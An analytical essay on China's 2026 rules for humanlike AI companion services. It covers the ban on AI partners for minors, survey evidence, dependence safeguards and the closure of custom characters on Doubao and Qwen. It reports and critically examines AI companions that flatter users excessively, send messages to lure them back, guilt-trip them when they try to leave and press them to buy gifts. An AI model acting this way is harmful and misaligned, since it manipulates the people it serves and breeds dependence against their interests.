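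The published reasons fit that reading. In *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary for the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, Jin Yu (2026) argued that companies exploit minors' wish to be cared for to gain traffic and profit. According to Jin, a virtual partner that grants every request wastes study time, weakens social skills and leaves teenagers helpless when a real relationship goes wrong. Some of these products also contain hidden sexual or violent content. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, made the developmental argument more carefully in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), published in the newspaper's overseas edition. Yao said teenagers need real company to learn to accept disagreement, refusal and uncertainty, and may form distorted expectations if they spend years with a companion they can adjust to suit themselves.

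These arguments are mostly about boyfriends and girlfriends. The best clue to why relatives were banned too is *"AI带娃"靠谱吗?* (2025), a report that the state broadcaster CCTV released a few weeks before the draft. It covered parents who share tips on using AI to mind their children. Some tools let parents create an "emotional stand-in", a character that talks to the child in the parent's own voice and tone. One mother, who had used an ordinary AI app, deleted it after about three months because her four-year-old no longer wanted to stay at school and play, and told her that AI was much more fun than the other children. If the drafters were worried about stand-in parents, requiring a parent's permission was no safeguard, because the parent giving permission would be the one setting up the stand-in.

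### The survey of 8,563 pupils

Xinhua, People's Daily and Beijing Review all cite the same 2025 survey in support of the rules. The survey, by the China Youth and Children Research Center, is the source of the claim that more than a fifth of minors only want to chat with AI.

Sun Hongyan (2026), who led the survey, reports in *中小学生使用人工智能的影响因素与核心能力* that her team gave a questionnaire to 8,563 primary, middle and high school pupils. The pupils came from cities and the countryside in Beijing, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Henan, Sichuan, Shaanxi and Liaoning. The team chose them by multistage random sampling, which usually means selecting areas first, then schools, then pupils. *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026) dates the fieldwork to June through August 2025, while other coverage gives July and August.

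Sun reports these answers:

- 21.5 percent wanted to chat with AI and did not want to chat with real people.
- 46.4 percent only wanted to ask AI when something was troubling them.
- 29.3 percent only wanted to ask AI, and not a teacher, when they had a question.
- 20.5 percent wanted to rely on AI and not think for themselves.
- 21.0 percent felt anxious because they used AI too much.

Sun's wording of the first item does not include "only". CCTV softened the item in another way, reporting that the pupils "tended" to prefer AI. The second item changed more. *AI成为未成年人“聊天搭子”，如何引导* (2026), a long article in People's Daily, reported that 46.4 percent confide in AI rather than in the people around them when they have worries. Sun's wording is about what children want to do, not what they already do.

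It is also unclear whether the percentages describe all the pupils surveyed or only those who use AI. Sun writes of "students", but People's Daily applies the 46.4 percent to pupils who use AI, and it would make sense to put such questions only to them. Only 61.7 percent of the sample had ever used AI, so if both the 21.5 and the 46.4 percent describe only users, about 13 percent of all the pupils preferred AI to people and about 29 percent wanted to take their worries only to AI.

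Another figure suggests the answers shouldn't be taken too literally. When the team asked what pupils used AI for, 71.0 percent chose homework and 35.2 percent chose chatting or sharing their feelings. More pupils said they only wanted to ask AI about their troubles than said they used it to chat or share feelings. Perhaps many of them were thinking of practical questions, or agreed with a statement that suited their mood that day.

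Even if its figures are accurate, the survey only weakly supports this ban. None of the reported questions is about virtual partners or relatives. A boy who would rather ask Doubao than his mother about a quarrel counts toward the 46.4 percent, but Article 14 still allows him to ask Doubao. The team surveyed the pupils only once, so the results cannot show whether AI made children withdraw from other people or withdrawn children turned to AI.

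Sun found that the share of pupils who preferred AI to people was 29.6 percentage points higher among those under very heavy psychological stress than among those under very little, and 25.1 points higher among those who got on very badly with their parents than among those who got on very well. Sun treats stress and poor family relations as causes of risky AI use, which is plausible. But heavy AI use could also cause arguments at home, and something else, such as bullying at school, could cause both. If Sun is right, the survey supports reducing homework and helping families at least as strongly as it supports banning virtual partners.

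*青少年发展蓝皮书揭示未成年人用网新特征* (Li and Su, 2026) reports on a larger study, part of an official survey series by the Communist Youth League and the China Internet Network Information Center, with over 49,000 questionnaires from 652 schools. Among minors who use the internet, 23.1 percent worried about becoming psychologically dependent on AI, while 64.2 percent admitted that they lacked self-control with short videos. Short videos look like the more common problem, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because worrying about a habit is different from having one.

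Zheng Yi, a child psychiatrist at Beijing Anding Hospital, said in *游戏之后，我们要开始担心孩子对AI上瘾吗？* (Zhao Zikun, 2026) that noticeably more of his teenage patients in recent years have been absorbed in AI chat. Parents often miss it, because a child who is quiet in his room seems fine. Zheng does not consider AI dependence a separate illness. He groups it with gaming as a form of internet overuse, often linked to anxiety or depression, and recommends treating those conditions. His patients were already in trouble when they came to him, so their cases show that harm occurs but not how common it is. That may be enough to justify a precaution for minors, and the ban is easier to defend on those grounds than on the survey.

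### Getting around the age check

The first practical objection is that teenagers will lie about their age. Jin complained that the minor modes in earlier apps were mostly for show because companies did not insist on identity checks. Sun told Zhao that children avoid them by using an adult's account or a guest mode. She also doubted that parents could switch the mode on for older children, saying that it might work with a 6-year-old but that a 16-year-old would probably not allow it.

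Children also have a good reason to leave minor mode. Xuanxuan, a secondary school pupil in Beijing, told People's Daily that she could only ask about homework in it, because the AI kept apologizing that it could not answer other questions. Sun explains that companies build these modes from a list of approved material and approve too little. She would like a mode with enough good content that children want to use it. Some children suggested to her that companies block only pornography and violence, but she thinks even that would be hard to do well.

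Article 14 partly answers the objection by making the company responsible for identifying minors, whatever birthday they enter. Some companion apps now ask users who say they are adults for a name and national ID number. This stops a child who can only offer a false birthday, but not one who knows her grandmother's ID number, because the check confirms that the number belongs to an adult, not that the adult is holding the phone. Face scans and software that estimates age from conversations would be harder to fool, but both would mean collecting more data from all users, including adults, in apps where people share secrets. Article 14 calls for both effectiveness and privacy but gives companies no guidance on how much of one to give up for the other.

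Yao replies that a minor mode and some pop-ups are not enough to fulfil a company's duty. Regulators should also look at whether the product is designed to keep users talking more and more, and whether the company acts when it notices a risk. That would also help the children who get past the check. Sun also thinks companies should fix the underlying algorithms, and suspects that AI in minor mode may flatter children more than it flatters adults. She offers no measurements, but this would be easy to test.

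### Parents who can see and block

Geopolitechs raised a privacy objection to the draft. In its example, a 16-year-old has confided in a virtual companion for years and has no other outlet. A parent decides that the teenager is addicted and emails the company, which deletes the whole history. Geopolitechs accepted that parents often need to step in, but asked how the law would respect a teenager's own rights over personal data. It also noted that a company would have needed consent from both the 16-year-old and the guardian to process the data, but would have had no rule to follow if they disagreed.

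The final Measures remove much of that conflict. They require a guardian's consent only for children under 14, and they no longer let guardians order deletion. But guardians can still block a character, and the result for a teenager is similar because she can't continue the conversations, even though they still exist.

Alerts to parents are a harder problem. If a girl tells her AI friend that she wants to hurt herself, most parents would want to know, and a quick warning could save her life. But if she is distressed because of what her father does to her, the same alert may go to him, and Article 14 makes no exception for this. Sun's figures suggest that strained families will be common among these users, since pupils who got on very badly with their parents were much more likely to prefer AI to people. A company could reduce the danger by telling parents that a child needs help without repeating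 what she wrote, which Article 14 seems to allow.

Many other parents may never open the parental controls. In the 2025 survey, 67.9 percent of families had no rules for using AI. Eight in ten parents said they had communicated with their child that day, but only two in ten children said their parents had.

### Teenagers with nobody else to talk to

For an isolated teenager, the ban may remove the only relationship in which they feel safe. A boy in his second year of middle school told the overseas edition of People's Daily that he felt understood when he talked to AI and did not have to fear being blamed. Liu Xiaochun, a law professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks people should not underestimate what AI can do for minors, including emotional support. She wants protection to shift from restricting children's use of AI to managing its risks.

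Supporters of the Measures can reply that Article 14 already does much of this. The boy can keep an AI friend who listens to him, and loses only the option of making the friend a girlfriend or an older brother. Whether he can find one depends on the companies, which may decide it is cheaper to exclude everyone under 18 than to enforce the distinction between a friend and a partner.

The ban on relatives could be harder on children whose parents have left the countryside to work in distant cities. Qin Ling, who heads research at a girls' school in Shanghai, visited more than 20 small rural schools to see how such children used AI companion devices. She concluded that chatting with AI relieves some anxiety but does not solve the problem behind it. The head of one school in Qinghai province asked her whether the AI could be made to say things other than praise. A device that spoke to a child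 as an absent mother would now be illegal, which might hurt or help a lonely seven-year-old. Trials of how AI companions affect loneliness, mostly with adults, do not show which.

Some evidence also links strictness at home to worse habits. Sun found that 36.6 percent of children whose parents forbade AI wanted to rely on it and not think for themselves, compared with 19.5 percent of those whose parents supported its use and discussed it. Sun concludes that children in forbidding families use AI in riskier and more hidden ways. Parents may also forbid AI because a child already overuses it, so the figures do not show that bans backfire. Still, a teenager who loses an AI boyfriend on a Chinese app can look for another on a borrowed account, where minor mode does not apply and no one is alerted.

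The Measures make no special provision for minors who already had a virtual partner on July 15, 2026. Article 20 requires companies to give advance notice when they stop providing a service, or to announce it promptly if advance notice is impossible. It does not require a gradual ending or support afterwards. Zheng told Zhao that some of his teenage patients believe the relationship is real and react to losing the AI as they would to a breakup.

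## The rule against fostering emotional dependence in adults

Adults in China may still have AI partners, because the ban in Article 14 covers only minors. For adults, the Measures restrict how the service behaves. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the target is the use of simulated feeling to manipulate people, not emotional expression or a humanlike appearance.

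Some companies have been more cautious than the rules require. In June 2026, UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, announced a line of lifelike humanoid robots for adults, priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. The Measures would not have stopped it from selling these to adults as romantic partners, but the company told Southern Metropolis Daily, for *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), that it treats the Measures as its baseline and that the robots offer only companionship, not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner.

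### What Article 8 forbids

Most of Article 8 deals with content, such as pornography, rumors and encouragement of suicide, but two of its clauses cover the relationship between the user and the service.

The over-catering clause describes a service that caters to users excessively, induces emotional dependence or addiction, and damages their real relationships. Suppose a man tells his AI girlfriend that his sister is selfish because she refused to lend him money. A human friend might ask what the sister had said, but the AI girlfriend agrees with him. A week later, it also agrees with his decision not to visit his sister at New Year. By spring he talks to hardly anyone except the AI girlfriend.

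董 and 汪 regard catering as a design choice. Companies tune the system to favor replies that match what users already think and like, because such replies keep people in the app longer and bring them back more often. The two scholars cite experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in Science in 2026 as "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence". They conclude from these that an AI's agreement tends to harden users' views and feelings, and may change how willing they are to repair or keep up a relationship. This is close to the chain of events in Article 8, although being less willing to make up after a quarrel is less serious than losing a sister.

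The manipulation clause forbids providers from using emotional manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Duan and colleagues think it covers improper pressure to spend money, as well as investment advice. If the AI girlfriend tells the man she will only believe he loves her once he buys her a 500-yuan virtual gift, the app is manipulating him into doing what suits the company. This differs from over-catering, which gives users too much of what they want, though an app can do both in one evening.

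### Must a real relationship suffer?

Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether a regulator has to show damage to a user's relationships before the over-catering clause applies. The disagreement is about how to read one comma in the clause, which Ma Yufei (2026), a legal researcher at Renmin University in Beijing, quotes in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接*. The special comma that Chinese uses between list items separates the catering from the inducing of dependence. An ordinary comma, with no "and" or "or", comes before the damage to relationships.

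Translators of the rule into English have to choose between "and" and "or". Latham & Watkins added "and", so a service breaks the rule only if it both makes users dependent and damages their relationships. Just Security added "or", so a service that made people dependent would break the rule even if they saw their friends as often as before.

The grammar seems to favor "and". The manipulation clause also puts the harm at the end, and Just Security treats that harm as part of the offense. But under a strict "and", a regulator would have to prove that someone's friendships had suffered because of a chatbot, so the clause would fail to protect some people who need it. A user who had just moved to a new city and knew nobody could become thoroughly dependent without the clause applying to her, because she would have few friendships to damage.

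A regulator could avoid this by treating the damage as a harm the service is likely to cause, without proving it for each user. Duan and colleagues' explanation of the clause fits this reading. They write that an AI that is always patient and positive may change what people expect from one another and weaken their ability to get along. Such a change would be gradual, and a researcher might detect it across thousands of users long before anyone could prove it in a single case.

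### What a service may aim for

Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Because the rule concerns the company's aims, a regulator who found such a goal would not need to prove that it had harmed any user.

Companies rarely write down that they want people to become dependent. They are more likely to have a target for average minutes per day, as almost every consumer app does. An app can also become manipulative without anyone planning it. If a company keeps whichever version of a character holds users longest, it may end up with one that sulks when they leave. The company could truthfully say that dependence was never its goal, but a regulator could reply that the company kept that version knowing why users stayed longer.

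The Measures therefore push regulators to examine the product as well as what the character says. Chen Zihan (2026) argues in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* that each message can be lawful while the accumulated messages amount to emotional manipulation. Regulators then have to trace the messages back to how the interaction works, the product's design and the purpose of the service. For example, an app that sends "I missed you today" whenever a user's activity drops is using a harmless sentence to get the user back.

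He Ziyao (2026), a reporter for the Yangtse Evening Post, gives a cruder example in *AI陪伴的“善解人意”，是慰藉还是“温柔陷阱”？*, an app that sends "I miss you" within two minutes of being installed. The over-catering clause is a poor fit because hardly anyone could have become dependent in two minutes. The message is much more useful as evidence of the service's purpose.

Article 10 also requires providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. Guidance on emotional boundaries could mean a character who declines to be someone's only friend, or merely a page of advice in the settings menu. In *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, Cui Jingzi (2026) proposes giving users separate, clearly labeled controls for the features that most affect the strength of the bond, so they could turn down the intensity themselves. An adult who likes her companion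 but not his midnight messages might well use such a control, but someone who is already dependent might not.

### What companies have to do

Articles 13, 18 and 19 tell a company how to respond to particular situations.

| Situation | Required response |
|---|---|
| Any user talks for more than two hours without a break | A reminder to watch the time, in the chat or in a pop-up, repeated every two hours |
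| A user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction | A pop-up or similarly prominent reminder that the replies come from AI |
| A user shows extreme emotion | Replies that calm the user and encourage him or her to seek help |
| A user clearly faces a threat to life, such as suicide, or a major financial loss | Intervention, for example an offer of help, and a call to a guardian or emergency contact |
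| A user asks to leave | The service stops promptly and does not use further conversation to hold the user back |

In City-Yuwa Partners' translation, the two-hour reminder applies to all users, and Just Security reads it the same way. Some accounts, including Latham & Watkins's, list both reminders as duties toward users who show signs of dependence. Under that reading, a company would have to time only the users it had already classed as dependent.

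The two-hour reminder is the easiest duty to check, but a heavy user may never trigger it. Article 18 does not define "continuous", so a woman who talks to her AI husband for an hour and fifty minutes, eats dinner and then talks for another hour and fifty minutes may never see a reminder. The reminder may also come as part of the conversation, so the AI could deliver it in character, saying that it is late and he worries about her eyes. This would satisfy the article but probably increase her attachment to him.

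Neither reminder requires an adult to stop, and an adult can close the pop-up and continue. Xinhua reported on the day the Measures took effect that platforms had to "limit excessive use", but time limits are mandatory only as part of the minor mode.

The AI reminder may not help people who are already attached very much. Duan and colleagues write that users are significantly less likely to become dependent once they know they are talking to a machine, but give no evidence. Users who wrote their partner's personality themselves hardly need to be told. Yao, the education professor, makes a related point about children, who may stop caring whether they are talking to a machine as the conversations go on and care more about getting a response. Many devoted users already know their partner is a machine, but the reminder might still help by interrupting the conversation.

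Crisis intervention applies to a much smaller group. Even severe dependence does not by itself trigger a call to anyone. Article 13 reserves the call for clear danger to life or health and for major financial loss, such as when a retired man tells his companion that he has just sent his savings to a stranger who promised to double them.

The article requires companies to protect users' privacy while they do this, which will sometimes be difficult. The overseas edition of People's Daily found that the companion apps EVE and MoMood ask adult users for an emergency contact's phone number. For a married user, that contact would likely be their spouse. A call could save the user's life, but it could also reveal their AI partner to their spouse unless the company describes the danger without saying how it found out.

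### How would a company know who is dependent?

Article 18 requires a company to give the AI reminder when it discovers that a user tends toward excessive dependence. According to The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction*, the draft would have required providers to monitor users' emotional states and levels of addiction. Article 13 of the final text only requires them to identify "safety risks", so a company that never looks for dependence may never discover any. But Article 10 requires companies to be able to warn about dependence, and a regulator could argue that this obliges them to look for users who need the warning.

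Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the greatest difficulty in applying the Measures is that the point at which a company should intervene is vague. The rules set no quantified standard for when an AI is "inducing addiction" or when a user's emotions call for human intervention. Zhang thinks this puts platforms in a difficult position. A company that sets its threshold low will interrupt thousands of contented users to tell them something they already know, and some will move to another app. If it sets the threshold high, it may have to explain to a regulator why it did nothing about a user who had stopped leaving her flat.

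Ma goes through the numbers a company might use: hours spent in the app, exchanges per day, the share of emotional words and the share of use at night. All are indirect, and a regulator can't determine from any of them whether the service over-caters. Each could also mislead. A nurse on night shifts will have a high share of night use, and a woman who writes tragic love stories with her character will use many emotional words, even if neither is dependent. A man who talks to his AI girlfriend for only 20 minutes a day will look like a light user, even if he has turned down every invitation since he started.

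Counting hours also tends to confuse dependence with enjoyment. Emotional dependence here means reliance that harms the user, and the harm happens mostly outside the app. A company could ask users, for example, whether they sleep less, see friends less or feel distressed when they can't log in. 董 and 汪 would combine questionnaires with signs from behavior, and repeat the assessment when a user's habits changed sharply, because people's mental state fluctuates. That would detect more than a timer does if users answered honestly, but users who expect to lose a companion over the wrong answer have a good reason to lie.

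Technical standards might settle some of this, but Ma is not optimistic about the current ones. The only compulsory national standard that applies to these services covers the labeling of AI-generated content. Most of the others are voluntary, and courts usually use them to judge how careful a company should have been, not as binding duties. There is no accepted way to measure over-catering, so the standards rely on procedures such as time reminders and limits on night use. A company can therefore comply by showing the right pop-ups without making its character any less flattering.

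Ma proposes grading services by how intensely they imitate a person, with heavier duties for higher grades. The grade would depend on how strong the persona is, how far the service caters to emotions, how much its design encourages people to keep returning, and how continuous the interaction is. The advantage is that regulators would be measuring the product, which the company controls, instead of the user's state of mind. But someone would still have to decide how much catering to emotions is too much, and Ma complains that existing standards leave out such judgments and cover only what can be counted.

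Excessive agreement is probably easier to measure than dependence. A tester could describe a quarrel between two flatmates to the same character twice, once from each side, and check whether it tells both that they are right. Repeating this with a few hundred quarrels would produce a score that a regulator could use to compare apps without reading anyone's private conversations. The score would not show whether users become dependent, and some characters may be supportive by design in a way their users value. But unlike hours of use, it would provide evidence about the "catering" part of the clause.

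No such test is compulsory, and the safety assessment has no separate item for dependence. Xin Yanyan, CGAIG's deputy secretary-general, identifies the same gap in an interview with the organization. She wants companies to turn the principles into product design that outsiders can audit. She also warns that someone has to define how far platforms may intervene in users' lives, since protecting users and respecting their autonomy can conflict. For example, an adult who is happy spending every evening with an AI husband might reasonably object to ByteDance intervening.

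### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Some engagement tactics are easier to observe than dependence because they appear in a single reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) tested how companion apps, including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, respond when a user tries to leave. A GPT model played the user and chatted with each companion. After the companion had replied four times, the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the answer. They collected 200 answers from each of six apps.

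Two people then read the answers for signs of emotional manipulation and sorted the tactics they found into six types. In one type, the companion implied that the user was hurting it by leaving. In another, it pressed the user with questions that seemed meant to get a reply. Some companions carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

The design isolates the farewell well, because every app received the same kind of ordinary goodbye after the same number of replies. It is less informative about long relationships, since a companion with two years of shared memories might behave better or worse than one that has sent only four replies. The 1,200 exchanges also can't show whether a plea keeps real people in the app or makes them dependent, because the user was a machine. Finally, the readers had to decide what counted as manipulation, and a line like "Leaving already?" could be either a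 guilt trip or ordinary politeness.

The study is relevant to China because it tested Talkie, the overseas version of Xingye. The results may not apply to Xingye, whose characters and settings may differ, and they predate the Measures. But a regulator could repeat the test on Chinese apps at little expense. Xin cited foreign research of this kind when she explained the new rules, saying that chatbots may use guilt and a sense of responsibility to prolong a conversation the user wants to end.

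In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues define this wider family of tactics as interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest and not their own. This is why a sad goodbye works differently from a flashing discount, which a shopper can ignore without feeling unkind.

### "Good night"

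Suppose a 26-year-old accountant has been talking to her AI boyfriend since 9:30 p.m. At 11:40 she types that she has work in the morning and says good night. The AI replies that the room goes dark whenever she leaves, and begs her to stay for five more minutes. She keeps talking to it for another 40 minutes.

Article 19 seems the most relevant rule, and it covers users who ask to exit through an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword. If "good night" counts as a keyword, the service should have stopped, and the plea was continued conversation that the article forbids. The company could argue that she was only talking to her boyfriend rather than asking to exit, and that the button to close the app worked. Cui would reject that argument because she thinks that once users express a wish to stop, the system must respond immediately and may not use emotional pressure to keep them. Her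 reading is more sensible, because people end conversations by saying goodbye, and the company designed the service to feel like talking to a person.

The over-catering clause fits this case badly because the accountant wanted to go to bed and the character tried to stop her, which is close to the opposite of catering. Nightly pleas could still violate the clause if a regulator may treat inducing dependence as an offense by itself. If all three parts must be present, the pleas probably would not qualify unless the company's character had also flattered her all evening and she had lost touch with her friends.

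Under the manipulation clause, the plea is clearly emotional, and staying up until 12:20 a.m. before work is not very reasonable. But one short night of sleep does little harm to her lawful rights and interests. The case for a violation would be much stronger if the boyfriend had said that a 30-yuan gift would help him get through the dark, and she had bought it.

Whether the company violated Article 10 would depend on what it knew. If its engineers tested a character that said good night against one that pleaded with the user to stay, and kept the second because it added half an hour to the average session, the test results would be better evidence of the service's goal than anything in the chat. If a language model trained on many romance novels produced the plea only once, the company's best defense would be to fix the problem as soon as someone complained.

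Her conversation passed two hours at half past eleven, so the company had to remind her of the time then, ten minutes before she said good night. She may have seen the reminder, and it may even be why she tried to leave. The company would have to remind her that he is an AI only if it had noticed a tendency toward dependence, perhaps after weeks of such nights, and nobody would call her emergency contact.

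The company could avoid nearly all of these questions by having the character say he will miss her, wish her good night and send nothing more until she comes back. This goodbye does not stop her from going to sleep, and the Measures do not forbid an AI boyfriend to be affectionate.

A harder case is a user who wants the companion to plead with them to stay. Some people build difficult characters, such as a jealous ex-boyfriend. If the accountant had written into her companion's persona that he hates to see her go, she would have asked for his plea, and the company could call it fiction between an adult and a character she wrote. The Measures have no exception for users who ask for such behavior. Her instructions would even make the over-catering clause easier to apply, since the company would be giving her what she wanted.

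## Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao remove their custom characters

Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba removed custom characters from their main chatbots between June 30 and July 15, 2026, although the Measures allowed adults to have AI partners.

### Three closures in sixteen days

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 30 | Tencent closes Yuanbao's characters |
| July 3, evening | ByteDance announces that Doubao's characters will close |
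| July 4, morning | Alibaba notifies Qwen's users |
| July 10 | Qwen's humanlike and user-made characters close |
| July 15 | Qwen's remaining "agents" and all of Doubao's close |
| October 15 | Doubao's deadline for saving old chats |

Tencent closed the agent service in Yuanbao's "AI apps" section, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. ByteDance's notice came three days later, and 第一财经's *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026) reproduces it almost word for word. ByteDance attributed the July 15 closure to "product function adjustments" (translated in Chen's *Are we human?*, 2026). For a time afterward, users could still view and save their characters' settings and past conversations. After October 15, the company would handle the data under its privacy policy, and users could no longer view or recover it in Doubao. ByteDance advised them to back up anything important by taking screenshots or sharing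 exported text.

Alibaba closed Qwen's characters in two stages. Chen reports that "humanlike interactive agents and user-created agent functions" were to shut down on July 10 and the rest of the agent service on July 15. Anyone who had built a companion in Qwen therefore lost it five days before the date given in most coverage.

Some reports have the details wrong. Lv dates the notices to June 3, presumably a slip for July 3. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) reports that Qwen's users had until October, the same grace period as Doubao's, but Chen and the newspaper Beijing Business Today, in *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (2026), report that Qwen's users lost access to settings and chats when the feature closed. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* claims that Qwen gave its users nothing, but according to Beijing Business Today, people with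 version 6.12.9 or later could export their conversations from the agent page before the closure.

Cheng (2026) reported in the Beijing News article *告别“赛博恋人”？* that the agent pages in Doubao and Qwen still opened on the afternoon of July 15, and the recommended characters still worked. Doubao no longer allowed new characters, and Qwen showed a pop-up about the closure. By that evening, Doubao's agent tab was gone.

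### What became of the old chats

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, but reports disagree about what they could take with them. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) described the three months after July 15 as a period for migrating data to Maoxiang. According to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), the notice mentioned only that users could create new characters there. The Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, reported in *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线* (2026) that users could move some of their data but not the memory of past conversations, which probably explains the disagreement. A ByteDance employee told the newspaper that the team still had to solve migration, so the company may have worked out a transfer after it wrote the notice.

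It is also unclear whether ByteDance erased the conversations after October 15. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites a Chinese news site's report that the company would permanently delete all the data. The notice promised less, and ByteDance could have honored it by hiding the chats from users while keeping them on its servers.

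Doubao's privacy policy does suggest that ByteDance would delete users' data. Hu (2024) reports in *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* that ByteDance committed in March 2024 to keeping personal information only "for the period necessary to provide Doubao services". ByteDance may have revised the policy since then, but the Personal Information Protection Law also requires companies to delete personal data when they stop providing the service, with exceptions such as when another law sets a longer storage period.

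The deadline was still in place in mid-October, when the technology site 爱范儿 reminded users of it in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). ByteDance does not appear to have announced what it did after the deadline. Deletion is the most likely outcome, though it would not remove what ByteDance's models had already learned from any chats used to train them.

### Did users get the notice and the copies they were due?

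Article 20 requires advance notice of a closure where possible but sets no minimum period. ByteDance gave 12 days' notice. Alibaba gave six days for characters that users had made and 11 for the rest. That is little time to end a two-year relationship, but it satisfies the article.

Article 20 was not yet in force when Yuanbao closed its characters, or during the first stage of Qwen's removal. A company that closed its characters before July 15 avoided the duties on ending a service, as well as every other duty in the Measures. Doubao's characters were still running on the afternoon of July 15, so ByteDance has the weakest claim that the Measures never applied to it.

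Article 10 might have required more, since in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation it makes providers responsible for safety over the whole life of a service, including its termination. A regulator could use this, together with the duty to protect users' mental health, to ask how a company would look after its most dependent users during a closure. But the article is vague about what such a plan would contain, and a company could probably satisfy it with a paragraph of advice and a hotline number.

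Article 16 requires providers to give users options to copy and delete their interaction data, including chat records, so The Next Web's claim that the Measures give people no right to take their data out is wrong. However, the Measures give users no right to move a working character, with its memory, into another company's product.

The Economic Observer found that Doubao users could not export their whole chat history at once. One woman, who estimated she had tens of thousands of messages, would have had to scroll through them and tick each one she wanted to keep. At two seconds a message, ticking 35,000 would take more than 19 hours.

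ByteDance could argue that this is still an option to copy, since Article 16 does not specify a format or require a bulk download. A stricter regulator might reply that the option is inadequate if hardly anyone can finish using it. The stricter reading seems to fit Article 16's purpose better, and ByteDance could have met it without much difficulty, since it could display the same messages on demand. 爱范儿 reports that Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy protection in October, told users they could still export their data if it had to close.

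Article 16 covers data from interactions, so it may also leave out the persona description, which users typed into a settings page before the first conversation. Both companies let users save the description anyway, though for many people it was the easiest part of the character to replace.

### Why close something adults may still have?

ByteDance's notice, as quoted by 第一财经, does not mention the Measures. Lv reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the rules, which doesn't match that wording but may well describe their thinking. Global Times explained the closures in its headline as a way to comply with government regulation. The ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct cause, because the compliance demands were extremely high and the risk too great. Doubao and Qwen did not reply to the newspaper's requests for comment.

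The timing supports the employee's account. NetEase Cloud Music closed its companion app, Miaoshi, on July 14, so four companies shut down similar products in just over two weeks. It is unlikely that all four made the same product decision by chance.

None of this means the government ordered the closures. *豆包、千问双双砍掉智能体功能，7月15日同步下线* (杨, 2026) reports that officials had already briefed the big AI platforms on the rules and told them to verify minors' ages and guard against emotional manipulation and overspending. A company can do both without removing its characters. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) says Alibaba's withdrawal would last until the company figured out how to comply, which sounds more like caution than obedience to an order.

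#### Too many characters to check

Several analysts cite the number of characters as a reason for the removals. Zhu Keli, founder of a Chinese research institute on the new economy, told the Beijing News that platforms could not review every user-made character in advance. Tian Feng, who heads another institute, told Southern Metropolis Daily that apps the size of Doubao easily exceed the user thresholds that trigger a safety assessment, and would then have unlimited responsibility for reviewing their huge number of characters.

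"Unlimited" is an exaggeration if it refers to fines, which the Measures cap. The Measures also do not expressly require anyone to approve each character before it goes online, but managing the content of millions of characters could still be a very large operation.

Tian cites Shanghai regulators' removal of 14,000 noncompliant "agents" as proof that platforms' own review was failing. Not all of these were companions. Ma and Zhang report that, in the same campaign, MiniMax was removing some that helped people gamble on sports. The figure still shows that users create agents a company would not want to be responsible for.

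The more serious danger is probably to the rest of the app. Doubao's characters were in the same app as a general assistant that hundreds of millions of people used. If a regulator froze new registrations or an app store removed the app because of one character, such as a jealous boyfriend, ByteDance would lose far more than the characters were worth to it.

#### Tutors that become boyfriends

The closures also removed characters that had nothing to do with companionship. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), summarizing the business magazine Caixin, lists language learning and scenario-based writing among the characters' uses. The Measures don't cover a character that only teaches French, so the reason for removing one is less obvious.

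Zhang Linghan, the AI law scholar, thinks the platforms were worried that a character built as a tool could become a companion over many conversations, especially if it remembered the user's feelings. The companies had too many characters to check one by one, she says, so they removed custom characters to be safe. The ByteDance employee gave the example of users who had trained a speaking-practice character into a romantic partner.

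This explains the tutors well, but the same thing can happen with the ordinary assistant, which all three companies kept. They probably kept it because it carries less legal risk. If a man falls in love with a homework assistant, ByteDance can say it never offered him a relationship. That defense is weaker if the app invited him to give the assistant a name, a voice and a jealous temper.

#### Cost, and a second app

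Compliance costs money too. An entrepreneur who closed his companion company in 2025 told the Economic Observer that the new rules would require several layers of safety checks, plus human reviewers. This could put a small company out of business. ByteDance can afford to write a safety assessment, so the continuing cost of supervising the characters explains why it removed them better than the assessment alone does.

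The companies also had less reason than before to pay that cost. A person at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, told the paper that when chats were only text, 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) cost a few tens of yuan. Companies were happy to give users free chats in return for data to train their models. By 2026 characters could also use voice and images, which cost far more to run. The consent rule in Article 16 has also made the data less useful. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst, told Global Times that the two companies might also be cutting investment in a business with limited commercial prospects.

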